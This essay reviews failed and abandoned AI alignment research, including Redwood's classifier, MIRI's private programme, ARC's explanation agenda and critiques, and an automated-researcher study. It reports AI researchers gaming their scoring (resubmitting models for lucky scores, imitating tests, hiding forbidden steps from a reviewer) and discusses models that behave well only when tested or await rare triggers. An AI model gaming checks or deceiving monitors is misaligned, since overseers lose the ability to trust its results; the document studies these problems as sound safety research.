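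One reader gave the story about the exploding eyes to GPT-3, a much larger model, which identified the injury when prompted to go through the text step by step. This doesn't show that Redwood's classifier failed because it was too small. A Redwood researcher pointed out that the team had written the story to fool its own classifier, so there was no reason to expect it to fool a different model. A fair test would be to attack the larger model with the same tool and measure how long it took to find a failure.

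Someone also asked why the team did not simply fix its mistakes and continue. A researcher answered that changing the task and the type of model would mean almost starting again, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check automatically. That was a reasonable choice, but it left the original question unanswered. Failures can easily stay inconclusive, because the people best placed to repeat an experiment have often moved on to more promising work.

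The follow-up was still worth publishing because it warned other researchers about specific mistakes and corrected a claim they might have relied on. A commenter welcomed it as a sign that people on the forum could overstate a result, admit it and move on.

### One researcher's failed projects

*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (June 2025) records failures on a much smaller scale. Its author, who was on sabbatical and learning about AI safety by doing short projects alone, briefly describes three that did not work out.

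The first concerned how language models multiply. Other researchers had found that models add numbers by representing them partly as angles, like positions on a clock face. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, so the author wondered whether models use a similar method with logarithms. One direction in the activations corresponded to a number's logarithm, but removing it had no significant effect on the model's answers, and the author found no sign of the angles.

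In the second project, the author trained small networks to memorise random true-or-false facts and found that they could store about two bits per parameter. This was correct but turned out to be a standard result. In the third, the author tested a new type of SAE that needs much less compute to train. The author improved its accuracy in reconstructing activations by 10 per cent, but was not convinced that the features it found were good enough to justify more work.

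The multiplication project produced some negative evidence, the memorisation project repeated a known result, and the author abandoned the SAE project because it seemed unpromising and time was short. All three write-ups could save someone a few days. A newcomer with the same idea about logarithms can read a few paragraphs, look at the code and decide whether to try something different.

A commenter objected that these were hardly failures, since each had a write-up and most failed projects never get that far. The commenter wanted to read about projects that ended earlier, and about embarrassing mistakes, because newcomers tend to repeat those. The author had already explained that the post covered only projects that "still have something to say". The author also replied that they had not expected anyone to read the write-ups in such depth.

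The next list, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025), avoided the word "failed" because of such complaints. It includes an attempt to control how much attention a model gives each of its instructions. People often put important instructions in capital letters, so the author looked for a direction in the activations that corresponded to capitals and turned it up or down. Early results were promising, but with a more advanced model any adjustment made the text less noticeable, and a second attempt gave no clearer results.

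Another project began as a plan to give AI models a well-known personality test. The scoring rules were not free, so the author used light-hearted online quizzes instead and reported that Claude belonged in Ravenclaw, a school house in the Harry Potter books. To the author's annoyance, this became their most popular post on LessWrong. The author's main work at the time, a project with Redwood, was not on the list because Redwood has high standards for publication.

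### What volunteered failures leave out

DeepMind wrote its account to explain a change of direction, Redwood wrote to correct a misleading post, and the independent researcher enjoyed writing up small projects. A team with no such reason might have moved on without publishing its results, especially if writing them up would have taken weeks.

The examples don't show how often researchers publish failures. Ten published accounts in a year could come from 12 failed projects or from 1,000. Working out the proportion would require a list of projects made before their results were known, and no such list exists for alignment research as a whole.

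Published failures may also differ from unpublished ones. DeepMind had the resources to run several versions of its experiment, which made the result easier to interpret and more worthwhile to report. The independent researcher deliberately left out projects that offered nothing worth reporting. If others choose in the same way, the public record will contain too many informative failures and too few confused, half-finished ones, making failed research look tidier than it usually is.

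The cases here are also all experiments. An experimenter whose method loses to a baseline at least has a number to report, while a theorist who gets stuck usually doesn't.

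## What never gets written up, and why?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about three years on research that it kept almost entirely private, then announced that the work had largely failed. It explained both decisions publicly, so outsiders know much more about this failure than about most unpublished ones.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI began the work in 2017, alongside its older mathematical programme on agent foundations. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the aims but withheld the technical details. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge number of values a little at a time to reduce errors. The resulting system can work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a completely different basis for powerful AI that people could understand and align from the start. Its staff built software to test their intuitions,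 much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares did not expect the new methods to classify images of cats any time soon.

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The institute would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that an advance in alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of result that would be safe to publish. It calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which makes a result more trustworthy but no quicker to compute. His contrasting example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though few people could have predicted this from the theory alone. MIRI did not know which of the two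 its own insights would resemble, and thought it might take a long time to find out.

Soares also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, because they would first have to think through the consequences of sharing them. They felt able to think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This evidence is thin because it consists of the researchers' own impressions, but a commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) described a similar problem in biosecurity, where talking publicly about how to prevent an attack could give someone the idea.

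The policy was meant to delay decisions about publication, not to rule it out. A participant in the discussion of *What I'll be doing at MIRI* wrote that it should spare researchers pressure to decide too early, without overriding the conclusions they reached after careful thought. Another participant warned against accepting secrets lightly.

MIRI also thought that few people would benefit from reading unfinished work. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that most people could reasonably wait for the condensed version.

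He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, donors would have less published work to judge it by, and outside researchers could offer less feedback. The reduced feedback matters most for vetting a proposal. Anyone could look for counterexamples to the ideas ARC published about ELK, but only people MIRI trusted with its research could look for flaws in it.

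One commenter on Bensinger's post made a related argument for several independent safety teams. NASA sometimes gives three teams the same software specification and runs all three versions, taking a majority vote when they disagree. A mistake in one version then does little harm, because the other teams are unlikely to have made the same one. Similarly, separate alignment teams are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. A third pointed out that future recruits prepare by reading MIRI's published work.

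In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the group's decision to go silent useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences of secrecy.

### The end of the programme

In December 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

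Soares did not know why it had failed. He named three possible causes, which have very different implications for anyone considering a similar project:

| Possible cause | What another team might conclude |
|---|---|
| MIRI carried out the work badly. | A team with different skills or methods could succeed. |
| The problem is inherently difficult. | The approach may be sound but need far more time or people. |
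| The underlying theory is flawed. | Repeating the work would be a waste of effort. |

This makes the project an inconclusive failure, like Redwood's injury classifier. But Redwood published its training methods, test results and suspected mistakes, so other researchers could judge for themselves what had gone wrong, while MIRI's readers have only the list of possibilities.

Speed also influenced the decision to stop. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a project moving too slowly was not worth continuing even if it might eventually succeed. Someone who expected dangerous AI decades later than he did could have continued despite the same results. The decision is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, and Soares still had some hope for the theory.

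The announcement said that some staff were leaving, while others would try to rescue the work or explore something else. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but that covered the whole organisation, including moving staff during the pandemic, so it is only an upper limit on what the project cost that year. MIRI also warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. Its papers on agency and decision-making did not cover its largest focus of the previous few years.

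An outsider still cannot tell which experiments MIRI ran, where they went wrong, or whether a new idea resembles one that MIRI tried. In a later account of its strategy, MIRI reported that it had supported the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, and that in 2023 it had made policy and public communication its priorities. It did not mention releasing the private results, and there is no sign that a full description appeared. Some of the ideas may have been used in other work without being identified as MIRI's.

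Outsiders have little information about work that is never written up. For example, in the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee, speaking personally, called a large research push in "2020/2021" the right bet but wrote that it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The push could have been the last stage of the 2017 programme or a different project.

The case for secrecy weakened once the project had failed, because an approach that does not work is less likely to help someone build dangerous AI. But some staff were still trying to make this one work, so the original concern had not disappeared. MIRI's leaders were also less inclined to write it up because they wanted to spend their time looking for a better plan. Clark's experiment in secrecy produced very little data for anyone outside MIRI, and a few pages about what the team had tried and where it got stuck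 might have saved others a lot of effort.

### Time, prestige and competence

Most researchers who leave a failure unpublished probably have more ordinary reasons. Writing it up takes work, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a write-up takes three weeks, and 20 other teams each have a 10 per cent chance of trying the same idea and wasting eight weeks on it. If they all read and believe the write-up, it saves them an average of 20 × 0.1 × 8 = 16 weeks in total. That is much more time than the write-up takes, but the author still falls three weeks behind on their next project.

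Whether a write-up is worth the time also depends on readers trusting the result. If only one team in eight would change its plans, the expected saving falls to two weeks, less than the write-up took. Aaron Scher similarly argues in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* that a failed project is close to no evidence against a technique if readers doubt the researchers' competence. An unknown researcher therefore has less reason than Google DeepMind to publish a failure, even if the experiment was just as good.

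Researchers can also expect little credit. Soares complained in 2018 that AI had no venue for papers that mainly reported that their authors had become slightly less confused about something. Such advances often sound obvious once stated. The Alignment Journal may now give some theorists a place to publish such work.

Lack of time can delay the write-up of successes too. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had solved the original version of a problem about how an AI system could trust the successors it builds. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. A researcher who postpones writing up a solution is likely to postpone writing up dead ends even longer.

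AI has made first drafts much quicker to produce, so writing up a result may be taking less effort. But someone still has to check the draft against what happened, and newcomers cannot post AI-written text on LessWrong. Faster drafting also doesn't help persuade a sceptical reader that the experiment was any good.

### Fear of doing harm

MIRI was not alone in worrying that alignment research could speed up dangerous AI. In *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a newcomer to the field argues that authors should consider this risk before publishing anything, and borrows a simple model from Christiano.

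In the model, A is the fraction of AI researchers who work on safety. B is how much they speed up AI in general, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on that directly. C is the harm of speeding up AI by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. If every safety researcher works for a month, the harm from speeding up AI is equivalent to losing A × B × C months of safety progress.

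Christiano suggested that A might be 1 or 10 per cent, B about 10 per cent and C about 10. The harm is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01 months with the lower value of A, and 0.1 months with the higher. The benefit is one month of safety progress, which on these figures is 10 to 100 times the harm.

That average is a poor guide to any particular paper. The newcomer points out that a method for turning a language model into an agent would probably attract more people who want to build powerful AI than a paper on agent foundations. An author would need a separate estimate for each paper, and nobody has a reliable way to make one. The newcomer also worries that a partly successful alignment method could prevent human extinction but lead to a future with vast suffering, a possibility the model leaves out.

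Neel Nanda replied that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He argued that their first projects are unlikely to have much effect on AI progress, but anxiety about publishing can drive them out of the field. Even asking a more experienced person to check a draft can be a serious obstacle for someone who is already nervous. Another participant, who thought alignment research might have done great harm by speeding up AI, agreed about beginners but worried more about people who had worked on the main problems for years.

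The newcomer largely accepted Nanda's criticism in a note they later added to the post. They said they had been too inexperienced to judge which research was dangerous, and that their determination never to contribute to AI progress had held back their own work.

Nanda's argument is even stronger for most failed experiments. DeepMind's finding that a linear probe outperformed an SAE, for instance, does very little to help a company build a more powerful model. A failed safety method can sometimes help by accidentally producing a useful discovery or warning a company away from a dead end, but a general fear of speeding up AI is a poor reason to keep quiet about methods that didn't work.

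### What companies hold back

A company may withhold results for reasons unrelated to whether a researcher wants to publish them. According to Axios, OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing. That prediction doesn't show how many results OpenAI has since withheld, or whether any were failed attempts at alignment.

Commercial interests could discourage companies from publishing failures in particular. DeepMind's negative results concerned a tool that many groups used, and publishing them revealed little about DeepMind's products. To publish a failure in its own safety training, a company might have to reveal how it trains a model or admit a weakness in a product. Companies may therefore publish fewer of these failures, but outsiders can't check because they have no list of internal projects.

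### A database of planned experiments

Scher's proposal was meant to address publication bias in experimental safety research. Researchers would record their plans in a public database before running an experiment. A linked journal would accept negative and neutral results, and ideally promise to publish the outcome whatever it was. The proposal would combine preregistration with something close to a registered report.

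Other teams could then find out what people had already tried and avoid repeating it. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small studies and use them to forecast how an AI system would behave. No human could do this. A forecast based only on successful studies would be misleading.

But Scher saw a lot of problems with the database. Someone would have to review the entries to keep out incompetent work, and the people best able to do that might have better uses for their time. Private research would still be missing. Many researchers would also have to support the database at once, since a few entries would not be of much use.

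Including dangerous research would draw attention to it, but leaving it out might create an obvious gap that a curious beginner could try to fill. Scher noticed that this argument "proves too much", because it would count against any clear map of the field. A researcher who finds something dangerous should not have to publish it, but if they preregister a plan and then go silent, others may guess what they found.

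The database might not make research more varied. It could keep teams from all trying the same bad idea, but teams could also use it to see what everyone else was doing and copy it.

Scher concluded that the proposal was probably not a very good idea, given its costs and the likelihood that it would fail. He suggested cheaper measures instead: well-known researchers could publicly encourage people to publish negative results, others could discuss the benefits, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

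The grants seem the most promising of these because they pay for work that researchers would otherwise do unpaid. In the earlier example, a grant covering three weeks' salary would remove most of the author's loss. But it would not make readers trust the result, and it would do little for someone whose employer forbids publication. It also would not show how many projects had failed, which a database of plans could. Scher's verdict is therefore more convincing as a judgement about saving researchers' time than about measuring publication bias.

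### The nearest thing to a register

The field has no general register of planned projects, but it does have an annual survey of current ones. Gavin (2023) complained in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning no shared record of what people were doing, or of what they had abandoned and why. This first edition of the survey tried to provide one by listing every agenda its compilers had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. It left out secret work and warned that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

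Later editions let readers follow some agendas from year to year. In 2023 the review listed a project by the Alignment of Complex Systems group on how language models interact. The project had about four people and $300,000. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) moved it to the Graveyard, the list of inactive agendas, without giving a reason.

The review has a separate list for agendas with no public outputs that year, but an idea on that list isn't necessarily dying. The 2024 list included Anthropic's work on training models to reason in plain language so that people could check their reasoning. The 2025 edition, by Arb Research, listed 17 outputs on monitoring models' written reasoning, a closely related approach.

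Even people who follow the field closely can disagree about whether an agenda has ended. The 2024 Graveyard included the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher. One reader objected that the team itself was gone, not just its name, because its leaders had left and no new work towards its goal seemed to be appearing. A compiler replied that another OpenAI team had continued a relevant part of the work. Both could be right, depending on how much of an agenda must survive for it to count as the same one.

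The Graveyard's coverage is also patchy. In 2024 it included MIRI's agent foundations team, with a note that some members were still working on alignment elsewhere. MIRI's private programme from 2017 appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2025 Graveyard, although its director had publicly described it as largely a failure.

The record of criticism is even weaker. Many entries in the first edition had a blank or a question mark in place of critiques. For the 2025 edition, the compilers searched for critiques through LessWrong links, academic citations and their own collections. That edition's *Methodology* page still calls technical critiques "somewhat rare" and warns that its coverage of them is probably severely lacking.

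A blank critiques field therefore does not mean that nobody has criticised an agenda. The entry for *Heuristic explanations*, a mathematical approach that ARC works on, lists no critiques, but it includes David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* among the outputs. Conversely, AE Studio reported that the critique listed for its own work did not exist, and that the link was a placeholder that an AI had apparently made up.

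The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, so mistakes like these are not surprising. They asked about 50 researchers to check the entries in their own areas, and have considered updating the review continuously instead of once a year. Continuous updates would make it easier to notice when an agenda stops, but someone involved would still have to explain why.

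## How quickly are weak ideas filtered out?

When researchers explain why a project stopped, they usually also give dates. These show roughly how long an idea was public before someone raised a serious objection, and how much longer it took anyone to change their plans.

### Six cases with dates

| Case | Idea or results became public | Serious objection | Work cut back or revised | Time to objection | Time to change |
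|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in ARC's contest on latent knowledge | January–February 2022 | Early 2022, from ARC | No general record | Weeks | Unknown |
| Redwood's injury classifier | 2022 (first results) | Later in 2022, from Redwood itself | 2022 | Under a year | Under a year |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group's project on how language models interact | Listed in 2023 | None recorded | Listed as inactive in 2024 | Unknown | About a year |
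| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Late 2023 | March 2025, from Google DeepMind | March 2025, at DeepMind | About a year and a half | About a year and a half |
| MIRI's private programme | November 2018 | December 2019, when MIRI called its results disappointing | December 2020 | 13 months | 25 months |
| ARC's explanations of neural networks | Late 2022 | 2025, from a former employee | 2026 | Two to three years | Three to four years |

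The intervals start and end at different kinds of events. Redwood's starts with published results, while MIRI's starts with an announcement made the year after MIRI began the work. DeepMind only lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, and ARC is still pursuing a revised version of its plan.

The table includes these cases because someone documented them, so an average of the figures would mean very little. An idea that a colleague refutes in conversation leaves no dates, and the typical weak idea may last hours rather than years. A weak idea whose flaw nobody has found yet has no end date. Debate has been public since 2018 and researchers are still testing it, so it has no interval either, whether or not it eventually works.

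The shortest and longest times to an objection both involve ARC. The shortest was for the contest entries, which were brief written proposals. The longest was for ARC's later agenda, which was much larger and which very few people knew well enough to criticize.

### What ARC wants to explain

ARC hopes to produce a mathematical explanation of why a neural network behaves as it does. No person would be able to read the explanation, but a computer could use it to check the network.

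The hope rests on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. One example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if the two members of a pair were independent, both would be prime about once in 14 × 14 = 196 tries. This chance shrinks very slowly for larger numbers, which is a good reason to expect infinitely many pairs. It isn't a proof, because the two numbers are not independent.

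A trained network is also a mathematical object, made of a huge number of values and fixed rules for combining them. If the principle is true, the network's behaviour should have an explanation too. ARC wants an automatic search to build up this explanation during training.

Testing the network instead would rely on an assumption that ARC wants to avoid. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with prime factors. Suppose a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and someone wants the average score of the first million numbers. They check 100 and find that 55 score +1 and 45 score −1, a total of +10. Sampling gives an estimate of 10/100 = 0.1, which assumes that the other 999,900 numbers follow the same pattern. A "mechanistic" estimate starts from a reason to expect the +1s and −1s to balance, so it treats the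 unchecked scores as adding up to 0 and gives 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001.

Researchers who test a model for safety assume, as with any sample, that its untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. That assumption is false if the model behaves well only while someone is testing it.

### Two uses for an explanation

ARC's first intended use was mechanistic anomaly detection. In the earlier example of the diamond in the vault, ARC would collect many cases in which the AI really protected the diamond and find an explanation for why the camera showed it. The explanation would always involve the diamond staying where it was. If the camera later showed a diamond but the network's internal activity didn't fit this explanation, the system would raise an alarm.

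David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published three posts in 2025 about obstacles in its agenda. In one, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi argues that an honest AI could set off the alarm too. Suppose a robber attacks with tiny robots, which never appeared in the original cases, and the AI defeats them with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a reason the explanation does not cover. Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar drill might cause a false alarm, while colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations. Nobody could settle the disagreement because there was no algorithm to test.

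ARC proposed distinguishing an AI that tampers with cameras from an honest one by deleting half of the AI's actions and checking whether the pictures from two cameras still match. If the AI was tampering with both cameras, one may now show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI was honest, the deletion might lose the diamond, but both cameras should show that it is gone. Matolcsi found an exception in which a robber attacks the cameras and the honest AI defends them. After the deletion, the AI defends only one camera, so the pictures differ and the test wrongly flags it as dishonest. ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.

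The second use is to estimate the probability of very rare failures. If developers run 10,000 tests and none ends in catastrophe, the true rate might be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. An explanation might show that the model causes a catastrophe only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000, and the three are independent, the rate is (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion.

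In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi points out that the three properties may well occur together, which could make the real rate much higher. How often they do depends on the people writing prompts, so nobody can find out just by studying the model. ARC answered that its estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but after a year of trying, Matolcsi still could not explain what that meant.

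A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that has almost no chance of appearing in any realistic set of test prompts, such as the prime factors of a particular large number that nobody can yet factorise.

ARC's only experimental result relevant to these hopes was negative. Its simple method for estimating low probabilities did worse than importance sampling, an existing technique that deliberately oversamples inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. Matolcsi praised the experiment but thought people should remember that ARC's method had done worse than the baseline.

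### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi's central objection applies to both uses. Given the word "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history that led to it, but the network has only learned that one word usually follows the other. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities, and anyone explaining the network has to take them as given.

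Once ARC accepts some facts in this way, it has to decide where to stop. "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" is also a regularity in the data. If ARC accepts that as a basic fact too, the explanation won't show whether the model is behaving well in order to gain power later.

At the time, ARC envisioned giving the search a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining the most important things first, instead of drawing a strict line. Ideally, the search would explain everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

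Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity is better by most standards, so the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model does not use, before it finds the model's reasons for behaving well. To prevent this, the score would have to favour explanations the model itself "knows", and Matolcsi was not sure that this makes sense.

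The objection changed the mind of at least one ARC researcher, who had first suggested in the comments that the agenda could produce something useful without dealing with empirical regularities. Matolcsi asked for an example. After talking to others, the researcher conceded that any realistic use would have to deal with these regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data. The researcher agreed that ARC should work on this problem alongside its other problems.

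Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about zero and recalled that colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. They agreed that the plan was extremely ambitious, so much of their disagreement was about whether a team with few partial results should expect to find the rest. Matolcsi thought the work might still produce a useful technique by accident.

### A plan that few people could describe

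In an early post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC divided its plan into three steps and said the second, finding specific enough explanations, was probably the main technical risk. Outsiders could agree with that assessment, but they needed to know much more about how ARC hoped to carry out the step before they could object in detail.

Most of that information was in the heads of Christiano and Mark Xu. Soon after joining, Matolcsi noticed that ARC had not written down many of its main questions, and volunteered to do so. ARC was very supportive, but Matolcsi's drafts never presented the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. Matolcsi kept putting the work off, waiting for a better understanding that never came.

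After leaving ARC, Matolcsi no longer had a reason to wait, since memories were fading and the agenda was changing in ways Matolcsi could no longer see. Matolcsi admitted in the posts that they probably contain serious misrepresentations, and that ARC may have had solutions Matolcsi didn't understand. Matolcsi also apologised for the delay, and said it was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its plans. ARC now recommends the posts on its site to people who want to understand the plan and the objections to it.

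Matolcsi had spent 15 months at ARC and could ask Christiano and Xu questions, unlike almost any other critic. If that was not enough to understand the plan fully, outsiders had little chance of producing a detailed objection earlier. MIRI's deliberate choice to keep its research private limited outside criticism, and ARC's research was also somewhat shielded from it, even though ARC encouraged an employee to publish.

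Objections to an unwritten plan are also hard to judge. When a critic describes a flaw, the people who know the plan can sincerely reply that the critic has misunderstood it, and readers cannot check whether that is true. The researchers most likely to understand the plan are those who stay, and they tend to believe in it. Someone who loses confidence may leave, as Matolcsi did, and then lose track of how the plan has changed. A rough written version would have helped even if Christiano and Xu disagreed with parts of it, because they could have corrected it in public.

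### The revised plan of 2026

In a 2026 comment, apparently written by Christiano, ARC answered much of the critique directly. It agreed that some of its old plan was worrying. In 2025, ARC had expected to accept certain logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. If it could do that, it was unclear why it shouldn't also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation.

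ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For a chess program, this would include how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning against a particular opponent. ARC would leave regularities unexplained only in data from the outside world, where it would look for the simplest facts it can find. One example is the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which takes up a tiny part of a network. A claim that the model always behaves well would not qualify as a simple fact about the data, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

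The new plan also avoids having to ration explanations. ARC imagines a family of estimators, written Gₘ(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion parameters and would record the structure the network acquired in training. π could omit unimportant details, since an estimator could work them out when needed by using more computation.

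This is a substantial answer to Matolcsi's central objection, although it depends on methods that do not exist yet. According to the comment, the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, but the new answers are "less ambiguous, more falsifiable", which should help ARC succeed or fail sooner. Matolcsi, who had taken longest to understand the old plan, apparently thanked ARC for the update in a reply, but reported being too out of touch to engage with it.

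In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced a return as executive director and estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work unnecessary. Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to give up any method that does not scale as well as training does. The low odds alone do not justify stopping, because Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over.

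Some parts of the plan are much easier to test than others:

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of networks with random weights | ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network. | Sampling proves more efficient for other types. |
| Find the structure that training adds | ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. | ARC keeps failing on small examples. |
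| Handle real-world data | ARC has spent very little time on it, but has identified some specific technical questions. | Estimates need more data or computation than sampling. |
| Detect abnormal reasoning | Nobody has turned the hope into a precise conjecture. | No clear test exists yet. |

The last row suggests that the field filters out weak ideas slowly. ARC's early post listed checking whether a behaviour happens "because of" a particular explanation as one of the plan's three steps, and ARC expected significant progress on it within six months. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes this step, anomaly detection, as mostly on hold. The researcher who wrote that post could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Without a precise claim, ARC could neither complete the step nor show that it was impossible.

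The first row gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a claim that could be shown to be wrong. Success there would not show that the other rows can succeed, because networks with random weights have learned nothing and have no motives to hide. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms, which outsiders can enter without understanding the whole agenda.

### Testing a method every hour or two

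*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, showed how much faster researchers can reject ideas when a computer can score them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI systems to look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including flattery, deception and inventing unsupported claims. The study, which also circulated under another title, compared AI systems with 28 human researchers.

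For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It could not change the paper later, so this was a form of preregistration. Another AI checked that the copy's program matched the paper and broke no rules. The copy then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and posted them with the code to an internal forum for the other four copies to read.

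A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If training raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of three to five such fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its overall result is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0, which is zero, so gains on some tests cannot make up for a lack of improvement on another.

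Chen and colleagues report between 44 and 221 attempts to fix each failure. The AI researchers tried 163 methods against deception. If all five used their full 48 hours, each averaged one method every hour and a half. The best method closed 82 per cent of the gap. Fast testing did not make every problem easy, since the best of 221 methods against flattery closed only 26 per cent.

For each failure, the team kept one test hidden from the AI researchers, because a high score on a familiar test may not mean much. The leading method beat the untrained model on this hidden test in all ten cases. A separate AI looked for bad behaviour in open-ended conversations, and the chosen methods did better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the team let the AI researchers optimise for a single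 test, the improvement did not generalise.

The 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The AI researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the AI researchers because the best of about 150 noisy scores will look good partly by luck. They could also learn from a bad score and try again, which the humans could not do. A bad score for a human idea was therefore often inconclusive, since the idea might have worked after one round of corrections.

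Fast testing can also reject good ideas. A method that needs several days of training would look weak after 30 minutes, and the AI researchers would move on. They also tended to try similar things. Because 98 per cent of the methods against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, the tests provided little evidence about other approaches.

The study recorded failures better than most, at least internally. Every method had a written description, and its score and code went to the forum whether or not it worked. Chen and colleagues plot the scores of unsuccessful methods alongside those of the winners. But the public release is described only as "Code and benchmarks", which may not include the roughly 1,600 short papers. Publishing them would give other researchers an unusually complete record of what failed, with each method specified before its result was known.

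### Why the speed depends on a score

Someone had to choose the tests before the AI researchers could start, and a mistake in those tests could have quickly sent the researchers in the wrong direction. One check, for instance, was meant to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but it could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten winning methods.

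Chen and colleagues found that the AI systems also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In others, it tried to make the training data imitate the tests or to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The team excluded these attempts, but notes that a system trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

For many alignment proposals, no one knows how to write a suitable test. Chen and colleagues give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of work that is hard to supervise, because people may be unable to tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. An unreliable judge choosing among 200 methods could pick the one that fools it best. Failures that nobody has discovered yet have no tests. Some of them may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which would slow each trial.

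ARC can use some of this speed, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. AI researchers could try hundreds of new estimators for random networks, because anyone can compare an estimator's accuracy and computing time with those of sampling. They could not do the same for anomaly detection until someone at ARC writes down what a successful detector would have to do.

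## Are promising ideas dropped too early?

In one forum thread, a user asked which alignment ideas researchers had more or less abandoned, and suggested six. When asked to clarify, the user said they meant ideas researchers seemed to have stopped working on, whether or not they had been right to stop. People still disagreed about much of the list.

| Idea | What it involves | What others in the thread thought |
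|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | Penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. | Little discussion. |
| Quantilizers | Choose at random from the best few of a set of trusted actions. | AI companies ended up doing something similar by accident. |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | A person and an AI pursue the same goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it. | Basically right and largely abandoned, because it is hard to make it cope with mistaken assumptions. |
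| Market making | One AI predicts what a person will conclude, while another offers arguments that might change the person's mind. | No more abandoned than debate. All such methods are hard to get working. |
| STEM AI | Train an AI only on science and technical subjects, so that it learns little about people. | Developers may turn to it later, though it might not work for long. |
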